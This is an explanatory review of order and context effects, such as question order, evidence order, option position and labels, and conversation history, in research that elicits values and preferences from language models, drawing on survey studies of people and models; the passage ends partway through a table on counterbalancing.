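# Question order and context effects when eliciting values and preferences from language models

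## What are order and context effects, and how are a model's values measured?

An order effect is a change in someone's answers caused by the order in which they receive questions, facts or answer options. It is one kind of context effect, which is any change in an answer caused by what surrounds a question while the question itself stays the same. Survey researchers have known about both for decades. These effects now also matter for language models (AI systems that write text by predicting it piece by piece) because researchers increasingly ask these models what they value or prefer and treat the replies as data.

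Much of the literature returns to a Gallup poll of 6–7 September 1997. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* recounts that Gallup asked half of its 1,002 respondents whether they generally thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then asked the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. The other half were asked about Gore first. Kang (2026) reports in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that 50% said yes for Clinton when he came first and 57% when he came second. The figures for Gore were 68% and 60%. Gore therefore led Clinton by 18 points when each was rated first, but by only 3 points when each was rated second.

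Each respondent answered in one order only, so nobody changed their mind in front of an interviewer. The effect is a difference between two halves of a sample, and nothing in the data marks either 50% or 57% as Clinton's true rating. (Figures for this poll vary a little between papers. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) points out that later analyses dropped the respondents who answered neither yes nor no.)

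Clinton's rating rose by 7 points when the question about him came second, and Gore's fell by 8, so the two ratings moved closer together. Survey researchers call this assimilation. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (2017) reproduces the figures from David Moore's 2002 review of such polls, which includes three other patterns. For the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, one rating fell by 8 points and the other rose by 4, which moved them further apart (contrast). In another pair, both rates rose, by 12 and 10 points (an additive effect), and for the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, both fell by 12 (a subtractive effect). A theory in which the second answer moves towards the first explains only assimilation. The best-known attempt to explain all four patterns is a model borrowed from quantum probability. It also predicts that the two answers disagree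 equally often in both orders, a regularity known as the QQ equality.

### What can vary

Question order is one of several things a researcher can change without changing the choice itself. One example of a short value question is whether a company should tell its customers about a leak that exposed 2% of their accounts.

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Question order | The company question comes first, then the same question about a hospital and its patients | The hospital question comes first |
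| Order of evidence | "The file held only old addresses", then "The company had promised to report every leak" | The promise comes first, then the old addresses |
| Option order | "Yes" stands above "No" | "No" stands above "Yes" |
| Option labels | A = Yes, B = No | A = No, B = Yes |
| Wording | "a leak that exposed 2% of their accounts" | "a leak that left 98% of their accounts untouched" |
| Surrounding task | The model answers the bare question | The model is drafting the company's press release and must decide whether to mention the leak |

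A question-order effect is a change in the answers to two questions when they swap places. An option-order effect is a change in the answer when the same options appear in a different order. A framing effect is a change in the answer when the same choice is worded differently. A model's deployment context is the larger task it is doing when it makes a choice, such as writing a press release.

Some of these changes give a sensible respondent more reason to change an answer than others. Swapping the letters A and B adds no information. An earlier question can add some, since a person who has just said that a hospital must admit its mistake may notice that the company's case is much the same. A press release introduces an employer with its own wishes, so a model that answers differently there has not shown the same defect as one that picks whichever option is labelled A.

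Good experiments change one thing at a time. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) presents each preference to a model first as a bare choice and then in a concrete scenario. Each version changes a single feature, such as the chance of success or the role of the person deciding. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) kept a standard and a premium product fixed and changed only the sentence before them, which might describe the shopper as browsing staff picks with notes on quality or a marketplace page sorted by price. They also listed the products in both orders, so that a preference for the first product listed would not be mistaken for an effect of the sentence. All 12 models chose the premium product more often after the sentences that emphasized quality, on average more than twice as often. Many human shoppers would reasonably do the same.

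### How researchers put the question

Elicitation means obtaining a model's values or preferences by asking it questions or giving it choices. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to run a questionnaire: a fresh session for each item, one running conversation, or a single prompt containing all the questions. Using fresh sessions prevents question-order effects because the model has no access to earlier items, but the order of the options and the wording can still affect its answers.

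Whether questions share a session also affects results unrelated to question order. Kreutner and colleagues had ten models answer 16 questions about warmth towards social groups in the role of each of 7,530 participants in an American election survey. For their reference model, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, asking the questions in a single prompt rather than in fresh sessions brought the spread of answers within demographic subgroups about 8% closer to the human spread, but hardly changed accuracy for individual people.

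In a running conversation the second answer depends on the first, and a first answer that the model rarely gives will rarely turn up for study. Kang gets round this by writing each possible first answer into the conversation in turn. He reads the model's probabilities for yes and no on question A, inserts "yes" as though the model had replied with it, asks question B and reads the probabilities again. Then he repeats the step with "no". The probability of a pair of answers is

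$$p_{AB}(\alpha,\beta) = p_A(\alpha)\,K_{AB}(\beta \mid \alpha)$$

where $p_A(\alpha)$ is the probability of answer α when A comes first, and $K_{AB}(\beta \mid \alpha)$ is the probability of answer β to B once α stands in the conversation. Suppose a model gives yes to A with probability 0.8, and yes to B with probability 0.9 after a yes and 0.4 after a no. B then gets a yes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If B gets 0.60 when it comes first, the order effect on B is +0.20, the counterpart of Clinton's 7 points.

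Researchers also choose the form of the answer. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a rating scale, on which the model scores from 0 to 100 how much it would like an activity. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the listed options. The model gets two descriptions of the state of the world and has to reply "A" or "B". In one version it reasons about them first, and in another it answers straight away. Researchers can also let the model write freely and then sort the text into categories.

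Forced-choice questions give clean comparisons but cannot record indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) added the replies "equal preference" and "depends" and asked 24 models to compare values in the abstract. These neutral replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model. Ranking values using only the comparisons in which a model picked one improved the ranking's agreement with the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that the neutral replies reflected weak preferences and not only trained caution. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral replies, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank the values.

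Researchers disagree about which way forced choice skews results. *GYROval* (2026) contrasts two findings. One is that models' choices drift towards uniform randomness once researchers correct for the order and labels of the options. The other is that models appear more aligned with particular cultures when the closed format is removed.

What remains is to turn the output into a number. At the point where the answer begins, a model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. Many researchers read these next-token probabilities as the model's distribution of answers. With $\ell_y$ and $\ell_n$ for the logarithms of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the share of yes is

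$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{e^{\ell_y}+e^{\ell_n}}$$

The alternatives are to sample many answers and count them, or to ask the model to state percentages itself.

The choice of read-out can greatly affect how consistent a model's answers are. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods over 32 million simulated answers to political surveys. They listed the options in the original and reversed order, with and without index letters, and measured agreement across these versions with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities reached 0.27, while making the model write out one valid option reached 0.74, and free text sorted afterwards reached 0.76. No method exceeded 0.34 in the smallest models. First-token probabilities seem closest to the model's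 workings, yet they were among the read-outs most sensitive to order and labels, at least when models predicted how particular voters would answer. A model asked about its own values might behave differently.

### One model's answers and a population's

In the Gallup poll, 50% meant that half the people said yes. A probability of 0.5 from a model is more like one person answering by coin toss. A hundred people split evenly between firm supporters and firm opponents of a proposal would also yield 50% yes, but they would give the same answers if asked again, while the coin-tosser would match the earlier answer only half the time. As Kang argues, repeated samples from one model show variability within one source and do not imitate a population of differing respondents; a collection of personas or of different models comes closer to that.

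The distinction matters for order effects because they concern pairs of answers. A voter's views of Clinton and Gore are related because they come from the same person, with the same politics. Two answers sampled from a model in separate sessions have no such connection. In a running conversation with one-word replies, the only link between the answers is the text of the first one.

A model given a persona can still vary less in its answers than real people do. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and asked them 15 attitude questions. Those attributes left most of the variation in the real participants' answers unexplained, and repeated runs of the same persona produced only 12% as much variation as that unexplained part. Lukauskas and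 Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found a related narrowing in 37 models that stood in for Lithuanian employees. One simulated respondent's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points, compared with 1.19 for a real respondent's. In some forced-choice set-ups, nearly all the probability falls on one answer, which is called saturation and leaves hardly any distribution to interpret.

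A model's preference distribution can apparently be stable and still be a poor guide to any group of people. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, sampled preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products from nine open-weight models. Each model's most probable outcomes settled quickly and remained stable when the prompt or the ordering changed, but the models disagreed widely with one another, even about those top outcomes.

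### Stored and constructed preferences

On one view of measurement, a preference exists before anyone asks about it, and the procedure distorts it. In classical test theory, which Suchecki and Florès describe as one of the standard models of a survey answer, X = T + E, where X is the observed answer, T is the true score and E is the error. Order effects are part of E, and the researcher's job is to reduce them or average them out.

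On the rival view, people construct a preference while answering. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces this view to the psychologist Paul Slovic and others. It cites as evidence preference reversals, in which people choose A over B when they compare the two directly, but then rate B higher on a numerical scale. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2015) interprets the Clinton–Gore poll similarly, arguing that answering the first question creates a context in which the respondent constructs the second answer.

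Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory to explain how people construct preferences. A person facing a choice silently asks themselves a series of questions and answers them from memory. Earlier questions bring up more reasons, partly because the reasons already in mind make later ones harder to recall. Johnson and colleagues used this to explain why sellers demand more for an object than buyers will pay for it. In their account, sellers begin with reasons to value the object, while buyers begin with reasons against. When participants listed their thoughts, an index running from −1 (all the unfavourable reasons first) to 1 (all the favourable ones first) was 0.62 for sellers and 0.26 for buyers. Instructing people to start with the opposite kind of reason made the price gap shrink or disappear, so the order of the reasons helped cause the gap.

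A model may also have no preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They say a genuine preference is stable over time and across equivalent wordings of a question, predicts actual choices, and fits with related attitudes.

A language model computes every answer afresh from its trained parameters and the text before it, so its preferences can't be "stored" in quite the sense a person's are. For a model, the claim can instead mean that a single ranking reproduces its choices across procedures. *Utility Engineering* (2025) defends this version. It assigns each outcome a utility, a number chosen so that differences between numbers reproduce the model's pairwise choices, and it treats order effects as a way of expressing indifference. If a model picks "A" whichever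 outcome is in that position, averaging over both orders gives 50–50. Fitting utilities to such averages improved predictions of held-out choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead concludes that a choice that flips with the order or the labels is a response to surface form and expresses no preference. On both readings, the model prefers neither outcome in that pair, but they differ on whether its other choices can be trusted. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) takes a middle position, using several hidden rankings instead of one.

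If preferences are stored, order effects should be largest where the preference is weak, and counterbalancing (presenting every order equally often and averaging the results) should produce the same ranking under every procedure. If they are constructed, the content of the earlier question should matter as well as its position, and a counterbalanced average covers only the contexts the researcher included. Some evidence fits both views. Wang and Busemeyer cite field experiments from the 1988 and 1992 American elections in which order effects on opinions about issues shrank as election day approached, and they suggest that practice had let people consider the questions together. The effects would also shrink if stored opinions grew firmer during the campaign. A sharper test is whether a ranking averaged over orders in one setting predicts choices in a setting left out of the average.

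## Does the order of questions or evidence change a model's judgement?

If a model constructs its answers from whatever is in its context, reordering the same material should change them. The most thorough comparison with people concerns judgements of guilt, not values. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, a task that Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people had already done in an experiment by Bartosz Wojciechowski and colleagues.

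### The same evidence in two orders

The task uses six real but simplified Polish criminal cases. Each begins with the charges. Two blocks of evidence follow, one pointing to guilt and the other to innocence, and the reader rates the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In some trials the reader gives a rating only at the end, and in others also after the first block. The researchers opened a fresh session for each trial and drew the case, the order and the rating procedure at random. They ran 720 trials per model with the basic instructions. The human data consist of 715 final ratings from 120 people.

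| Incriminating evidence | Ratings requested | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Final only | 4.54 | 3.54 | 4.79 |
| Last | Final only | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.02 |
| First | Intermediate and final | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.75 |
| Last | Intermediate and final | 5.77 | 6.04 | 5.35 |

When people and models rated guilt only once, putting the incriminating evidence last raised the mean rating by 0.84 points for people, 1.23 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. Psychologists call this a recency effect, because the latest information counts for more.

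GPT-5.2's gap of 0.23 could easily arise by chance, since its ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.4 and each row of the table rests on fewer than 200 of them. But the order effect is clear (p < 0.001) in an analysis that removes the large differences between cases and pools both rating procedures. Much of the effect probably comes from the trials with an intermediate rating, where the gap was 0.60. Random sampling of answers does not explain the pattern in either model. When Bessis and colleagues repeated the trials at a setting that makes replies less variable, the mean ratings correlated with the originals at about 0.99.

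By the rules of probability, order should not matter. Write G for the incriminating evidence and I for the exonerating evidence. Someone who reads G first and then I should arrive at

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid G,I)}{P(\text{innocent}\mid G,I)}=\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\times\frac{P(G\mid \text{guilty})}{P(G\mid \text{innocent})}\times\frac{P(I\mid \text{guilty},G)}{P(I\mid \text{innocent},G)}$$

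The last two fractions multiply to the ratio for both pieces of evidence together, which is the same in either order. A random draw decided which evidence came last, so the order carried no information here. In ordinary text it sometimes does, since writers often put a correction or a conclusion last. Bessis and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up this regularity, which would be sensible to rely on when reading a newspaper.

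The usual explanation for order effects in people may not apply to models. Bessis and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Kristi Costabile and Stanley Klein, in which mock jurors were more likely to convict when the incriminating evidence came late, even when told to withhold judgement until the end. Costabile and Klein thought that late evidence was easier to remember. A model has the whole case in its prompt when it answers, so forgetting in that sense can't be the cause. Position in the prompt might be the cause, because reversing the evidence also moves each block nearer to the question or further from it. The experiment on models had no filler text to separate the effect of this distance from the effect of order.

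The human and model figures are also not perfectly comparable. The models read English translations and saw one case per session. Each person rated about six cases, so judging one case could have affected how they judged the next.

### The effect of an intermediate rating

Asking people for a rating halfway through made the latest evidence count for even more. Their final guilt rating fell by 0.54 points when the exonerating evidence came last and rose by 0.39 when the incriminating evidence did. Similarly, in earlier experiments by Lee White and colleagues with pairs of contrasting advertisements, people judged the second one more extremely if they had rated the first.

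With GPT-4o, by contrast, an intermediate rating raised the final guilt rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the incriminating evidence came first and by 1.27 when it came last. Bessis and colleagues call this general rise a measurement bias. GPT-5.2 was somewhat closer to the human pattern. The intermediate rating lowered its final rating by only 0.04 points when the incriminating evidence came first and raised it by 0.33 when it came last.

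In people and both models, the gap between the two orders grew when there was an intermediate rating. It rose from 0.84 to 1.77 in people, from 1.23 to 1.80 in GPT-4o and from 0.23 to 0.60 in GPT-5.2. The combined analysis found no reliable difference between the three in how much the gap grew (p = 0.35). GPT-4o was the only one whose guilt ratings also rose overall.

Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may anchor on its own earlier number, so that its second rating moves towards its first. Anchoring could explain the rise in GPT-4o's final rating when the incriminating evidence came first, because the intermediate rating, based on that evidence alone, was presumably high. When the exonerating evidence came first, the intermediate rating was presumably low and should have lowered the final one, but the final rating rose by more than in the other order. Anchoring alone therefore seems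 unlikely to explain both results. The researchers propose replacing the intermediate rating with a question unrelated to guilt. If final ratings still rose, the cause would be the extra step rather than the judgement the model made in it.

### Why better instructions did not remove the effect

Bessis and colleagues also ran 720 trials per model with each of three alternative instructions. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, another to take its time and reason carefully, and the third to be ready to justify its rating from details of the case. Only the instruction to reason carefully reliably reduced the order effect in GPT-4o, by 0.32 points from an average of about 1.5. In GPT-5.2, the instruction to be ready to justify the rating roughly doubled the order effect, adding 0.39 points, while the other two changed it by less than 0.1 points. None of the three reliably changed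 the effect of an intermediate rating in GPT-4o, but two strengthened it in GPT-5.2.

A likely reason is that the instructions changed little about the task. The evidence arrived in the same order, and the model had to reply with only a number, so it could not reason in writing. Bessis and colleagues deliberately left out step-by-step reasoning because it overlaps with the intermediate judgements whose effect they wanted to measure. It is unclear whether written reasoning would reduce the order effect.

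### Questionnaires within one conversation

One might expect earlier items in a questionnaire to matter less than earlier evidence in a criminal case, because the items are separate questions, while the two blocks of evidence bear on the same one. Researchers often avoid the issue by asking one question per prompt, which *SCBO* (2026) describes as the prevailing practice when models stand in for survey respondents.

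In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call asking a model each question in isolation a "Disney World" test, because real conversations have a history. They gave seven models 120 personality statements, such as "Love to daydream", with five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". They presented each statement either in a fresh session or in one long conversation that included the model's earlier answers.

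Keeping earlier exchanges in the conversation often made the answers more consistent. When the researchers reworded the options in three ways, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same score under all three for 12% of the statements in isolation and 70% in conversation. The largest Llama model became less consistent, dropping from 62% to 37%. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the gains to in-context learning, in which a model treats earlier exchanges as examples to follow. If they are right, the added consistency is poor evidence of a stable personality, because a model could produce it by continuing the pattern of its first few answers.

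Keeping the conversation also gave GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo very different personality profiles from the ones they had without it. It is hard to say which profile is more accurate. When the same two models played 32 fictional characters, keeping the conversation brought their profiles slightly closer to human ratings of those characters.

To test question order, Sandhan and colleagues arranged the statements at random, grouped them by trait, or rotated through the five traits. The profiles of the two GPT models hardly changed, and a 2013 study had found much the same for people. The profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when the statements were grouped by trait. Grouping would be expected to cause drift in a model that follows its own earlier answers, because each answer comes straight after several on the same theme. The test covered only these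 four models, all from 2024 or earlier. It also compared averages over many statements, which can stay the same while individual answers change in opposite directions.

Models' answers on other tasks also depend on what else is in the session. In the simulated American survey by Kreutner and colleagues, nine of ten models matched the real spread of feelings within demographic subgroups more closely when they answered all 16 questions in one conversation than when they answered each question in a fresh session. The smallest model improved most, with its average distance from the human distribution falling from 27.5 to 18.7 points on a 100-point scale. The real participants had also answered a questionnaire, so an accurate simulation may include some carry-over between items. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that models rated a business venture differently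 on ten criteria when they gave the ratings together instead of separately, and it recommends separate prompts when independent ratings are needed. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), a Llama model sometimes answered the same question differently in different conversations, and generally did so more often when the conversation had stayed on one topic.

### Carry-over from the question and from the answer

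When one question follows another in a conversation, the model's context includes both the earlier question and its own answer, and either could affect its next answer. Being asked whether a hospital should admit a mistake may lead the model to give honesty more weight in the next question, whatever it answered to the first. If it answered "yes", it may also answer "yes" to the next question to be consistent, or just because "yes" is the last answer in the text.

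Sandhan and colleagues tested whether earlier answers influence later ones by changing every previous reply to option (c), "neither accurate nor inaccurate", while keeping the statements the same. The models had originally chosen this option only two or three times in 120. With the altered replies, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely. The earlier answers therefore strongly affected the later ones, but the models may have continued the unusual run of identical letters without adopting a neutral view of themselves. False answers with varied letters would make a better test.

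A cleaner method is to hide the model's first answer and leave the question in place. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then to give a final answer. They either left its first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Some versions added advice that supposedly came from another model. Across all versions, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the first one was visible and there was no advice.

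The bias depended on who appeared to have given the first answer. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another model, showing that answer made no significant difference to how often Gemma switched (33.2% of cases with the answer visible, 31.3% with it hidden). The model also wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. In an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and it departed from that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real first answer. A question about values has no such obvious right answer, so a false earlier answer might have more influence there.

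Separating the effect of an earlier question from the effect of its answer requires one condition that hides the answer and another with no history at all. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) includes both. It tested three models by asking a factual question again under three conditions: with no history, after the original question and the fixed reply "I have noted the question.", or after the original question and the model's own correct answer. One model gave 41 correct replies out of 46 with no history, 42 with the fixed reply and 32 with its own answer in view. The earlier question alone made practically no difference to that model, but seeing its earlier answer led to fewer correct replies, even though that answer was correct. The final prompt told the model to disregard prior claims, which may have steered it away from what it had said. In the other two models, the three conditions differed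 by at most two replies.

Both experiments repeat a single question, but the method would also work for a pair of value questions, A and B. Let $b_0$ be the probability of yes to B when B comes first, $b_Q$ the probability after A with a neutral reply, and $\bar b$ the average probability after the model's own answers to A. The order effect on B then splits into two parts:

$$\bar b-b_0=(b_Q-b_0)+(\bar b-b_Q)$$

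The first part comes from the earlier question and the second from the earlier answer. Take again the model that says yes to B with probability 0.80 after answering A and 0.60 when B comes first, an order effect of 0.20. If the neutral reply gives 0.65, the question accounts for 0.05 and the answer for 0.15. (A neutral reply is itself a slightly strange thing to find in a conversation, so it would be wise to try several.)

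A model's answer to one question can carry over to the next even when the order effect is zero. Suppose a model is equally likely to say yes or no to question A. It says yes to question B with probability 0.6 when B comes first or follows a neutral reply, 0.9 after a yes to A, and 0.3 after a no. The average when B follows A is still 0.6, although each answer to A shifts the probability of a yes to B by 0.3. A study that compares only average answers in the two orders would miss this carry-over.

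### How much of this applies to values?

There is little direct evidence on whether question order changes the values a model expresses. Kang tested the QQ equality by reversing the order within 18 pairs of questions, and says he found no earlier test of it on models that kept their answers in the conversation. The closest studies on values ask their questions in a fixed order.

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024; *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*) gave language models a standard 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, from caring for friends to holding power over others. In their main experiments, they put all the items in one prompt, but in a side analysis they gave two Llama 3.1 models the items one at a time. The format significantly affected how closely the models' rankings of the values matched the typical human ranking in some conditions, such as the larger model with no persona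 (p = 0.004), but not in others.

Rozen and colleagues also measured how far the correlations between a model's values departed from the human pattern, with 0 as a perfect match. With moderately random sampling, presenting the items one by one brought the larger model closer to people when it played a persona it had written itself (from 0.40 to 0.20), but moved it further away when it played someone identified only by a title and surname (from 0.44 to 0.69). This suggests that the format matters, but not in a consistent direction. The researchers do not specify whether the model could see its earlier answers when items were presented one by one, so the result can't be attributed to carry-over. Similarity to people is also an indirect measure of the format's effect, because two sets of answers can differ from each other and still be equally close to the human average.

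*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that people's moral judgements shift with the order of the scenarios, and describes it as unsettled whether models are more sensitive to such effects than people are. Its experiment shows each pair of wrongs in both orders, which balances position within a pair but does not test whether one dilemma affects the answer to the next.

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) presented dilemmas in sequence. They had GPT-4o generate five-step stories and kept 3,302 after filtering by hand. Nine models worked through the stories with the earlier steps and their own earlier choices in context. In one story, someone short of money finds a wallet, a stranger demands it, and by the fifth step a police officer is threatening legal consequences. The models' preferences shifted as the stories progressed. On a scale from −0.5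 (always avoided) to 0.5 (always chosen), Gemini's preference for fairness rose from 0.026 to 0.182 between the first and last steps, while Claude's preference for sanctity fell from 0.02 to −0.083. Preferences for care stayed between about 0.13 and 0.24 in all nine models.

These shifts are not order effects in the strict sense. The steps always run from mild to severe, so a model may choose differently at step five because the dilemma has changed. The stories also continue the same way whatever the model chose. In the wallet story, step four begins with the finder refusing to hand the wallet over, even if the model had just decided to give it up, so the model's history may contain a choice that the story contradicts.

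Wu and colleagues also tested the dilemmas in isolation. They report that models then made short-term choices centred on care, with little coherence from one step to the next, whereas in the full sequence their priorities changed but stayed coherent. They give no figures for this difference. An informative test would compare the model's choice at step five with no history, with the earlier steps and neutral replies, and with the earlier steps and its own choices. Reversing two dilemmas of similar severity would show whether their order matters.

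## How much is due to the position and label of the options?

A value question lists its answer options in some order, even when it is asked alone. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to subjects such as religion and politics. Each model answered every question in its original form and in ten altered forms, for a total of more than 167,000 simulated interviews. Some alterations changed only the question, with typing errors, synonyms or a paraphrase. Others changed the options, for instance by reversing the scale, dropping "don't know" or adding a middle category.

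### A pull towards the last option

All nine models favoured the last option. When the researchers reversed a list, moving the first option to the end, models chose that option 5% to 2,027% more often. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last. These percentages depend heavily on how often a model chose the option to begin with. For example, an answer that rises from 1% of replies to 21% gains 20 percentage points but becomes 21 times as common.

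*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) put survey questions to models answering as members of demographic groups and reversed the scale in half the samples. The average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, again towards options later in the list. On a five-point scale, that is most of the distance between adjacent answers.

In the experiments by Rupprecht and colleagues, reversing the answer scale changed the answers more than removing the "don't know" option did. Combining the reversed scale with a paraphrased question changed the answers most for eight of the nine models. Larger models generally gave more stable answers, and nearly all models were more stable on short scales than on long ones.

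Models sometimes favour the start of the list rather than the end. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten possible answers, each reflecting the outlook of a different group of cultures. If position made no difference, each answer would receive 10% of its selections in each of the ten places on the list. The answer for Confucian Asia received 15.6% of its selections when it was listed first, and nine of the ten answers showed some advantage in that place. *CCD-Bench* calls the bias negligible overall, but it pools all 17 models, so opposite leanings in different models could partly cancel out. The direction may differ here because the options don't form a scale from agreement to disagreement.

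Reordering also changes what models choose when the options are things to buy. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 tasks to six models, 100 times each, and to 100 American adults. One task was to pick one of four flights, where the least polluting flight cost more. People chose it 28% of the time, Claude and Llama 3 about half the time, and Llama 2 and Gemini never. When the researchers put the options in three other orders on two of the multiple-choice tasks, all six models' choices changed substantially.

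A figure such as Claude's 50% may therefore partly reflect the order in which the researchers listed the options. The gap between models and people is harder to explain by order, because none of the orders brought the models' choices close to the human ones, and models also differed from people on the 19 tasks that had no ordered options. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Comparison with people

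The order of options affects people's answers too. In written surveys, people tend to prefer options near the top of the list (a primacy effect), but when an interviewer reads the options aloud, they usually prefer those near the end (a recency effect). Rupprecht and colleagues expected models to show primacy because they receive the options as text, but found recency. The bias they call human-like therefore resembles that of people who hear the options. It may also be larger than the bias in people, since *Beyond Marginal Distributions* describes human order effects as generally modest, and *GYROval* cites researchers who think primacy in self-completed questionnaires has little practical importance.

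Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues had earlier cast doubt on the comparison with people in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024). They tested nine models, mostly from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, on 2,578 pairs of questions. In some pairs, the second version made a change that sways people, such as reversing a list or adding an opening like "Wouldn't you agree". In others, it contained typing errors, which don't change people's answers. They sampled 50 answers to each version.

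No model's answers shifted in the human direction on all five biases tested, and every model's answers shifted significantly in response to some typing errors. Training on human feedback did not make the models respond more like people. The chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the versions without this training to changes that sway people, and more to typing errors.

Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and its biases, but Rupprecht and colleagues later found that all nine of their models had an order bias in the same direction and that the larger ones gave steadier answers. When a question has a right answer, order may have little effect on a recent model's answers. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the options in three sorting tasks for gemma4-31b, a model with 31 billion parameters. The model changed its answer on 2.4% of items in the task with five options,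 and on 0.9% and 0% of items in the two tasks with three. This stability may not carry over to value questions, which have no right answer to keep the choice steady.

The order of options can affect models' judgements even when it has little effect on people's. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o with an earlier human sample on judgements about men and women in various professions. Whether the man or the woman came first made no significant difference to people's judgements, but it made a large difference to both models' judgements, and the size of that difference varied with the profession.

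### Position or letter?

Swapping two options usually changes both their positions and their labels. If "tell the customers" moves from first to second, its label also changes from A to B, so either the position or the label could cause a change in the answer.

On knowledge tests, an option's letter seems to matter more than its position. *GYROval* describes experiments by Zheng and colleagues with 1,000 multiple-choice questions whose right answers were spread evenly over four letters. LLaMA-30B chose A for 34.6% of them and D for 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%. Moving the letters to different positions hardly changed the imbalance, but removing them reduced it sharply. On a measure of how unevenly a model performs across the options, removing the letters lowered GPT-3.5's score from 5.5 to 1.0 and the smaller Falcon-7B's from 28.7 to 13.7.

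*Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* tested 43 models on a US Census Bureau questionnaire and found that the order and labels of the options governed their answers, with a bias towards the option labelled A. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a bias towards "yes" or "no" that depends on the model. Such a bias also makes answers to yes/no moral dilemmas harder to interpret.

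Because the favoured letter differs between models, a fixed order can raise one model's score on a value and lower another's. *GYROval* has this weakness because it showed the options in a fixed order, and the answer that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 items that an automatic check could classify. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the surviving records do not include the pilot's size or the models it covered.

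Telling a model that the order is random does not remove its bias toward particular positions or labels. *GYROval* cites work by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the bias.

### What averaging over both orders hides

The standard remedy for position effects is counterbalancing, which varies the order so that each option appears equally often in each position. Four options have 24 possible orders, but rotating the list achieves this balance with only four. Repeating the question in a single order makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased. *GYROval* describes a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which using a fixed budget for several orders instead of more repeats raised GPT-4's agreement score from 60.9% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%.

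An average over both orders can still mislead. Suppose a researcher asks whether a company should tell its customers about a leak, with the options "tell them" and "keep quiet". Write $p_1$ for the probability that a model chooses "tell them" when it stands first and $p_2$ for the probability when it stands second. The counterbalanced score is $(p_1+p_2)/2$. If the model answers once in each order, the probability that its two choices differ is

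$$\text{conflict rate}=p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2$$

| Model's behaviour | "Tell them" when first | "Tell them" when second | Average | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
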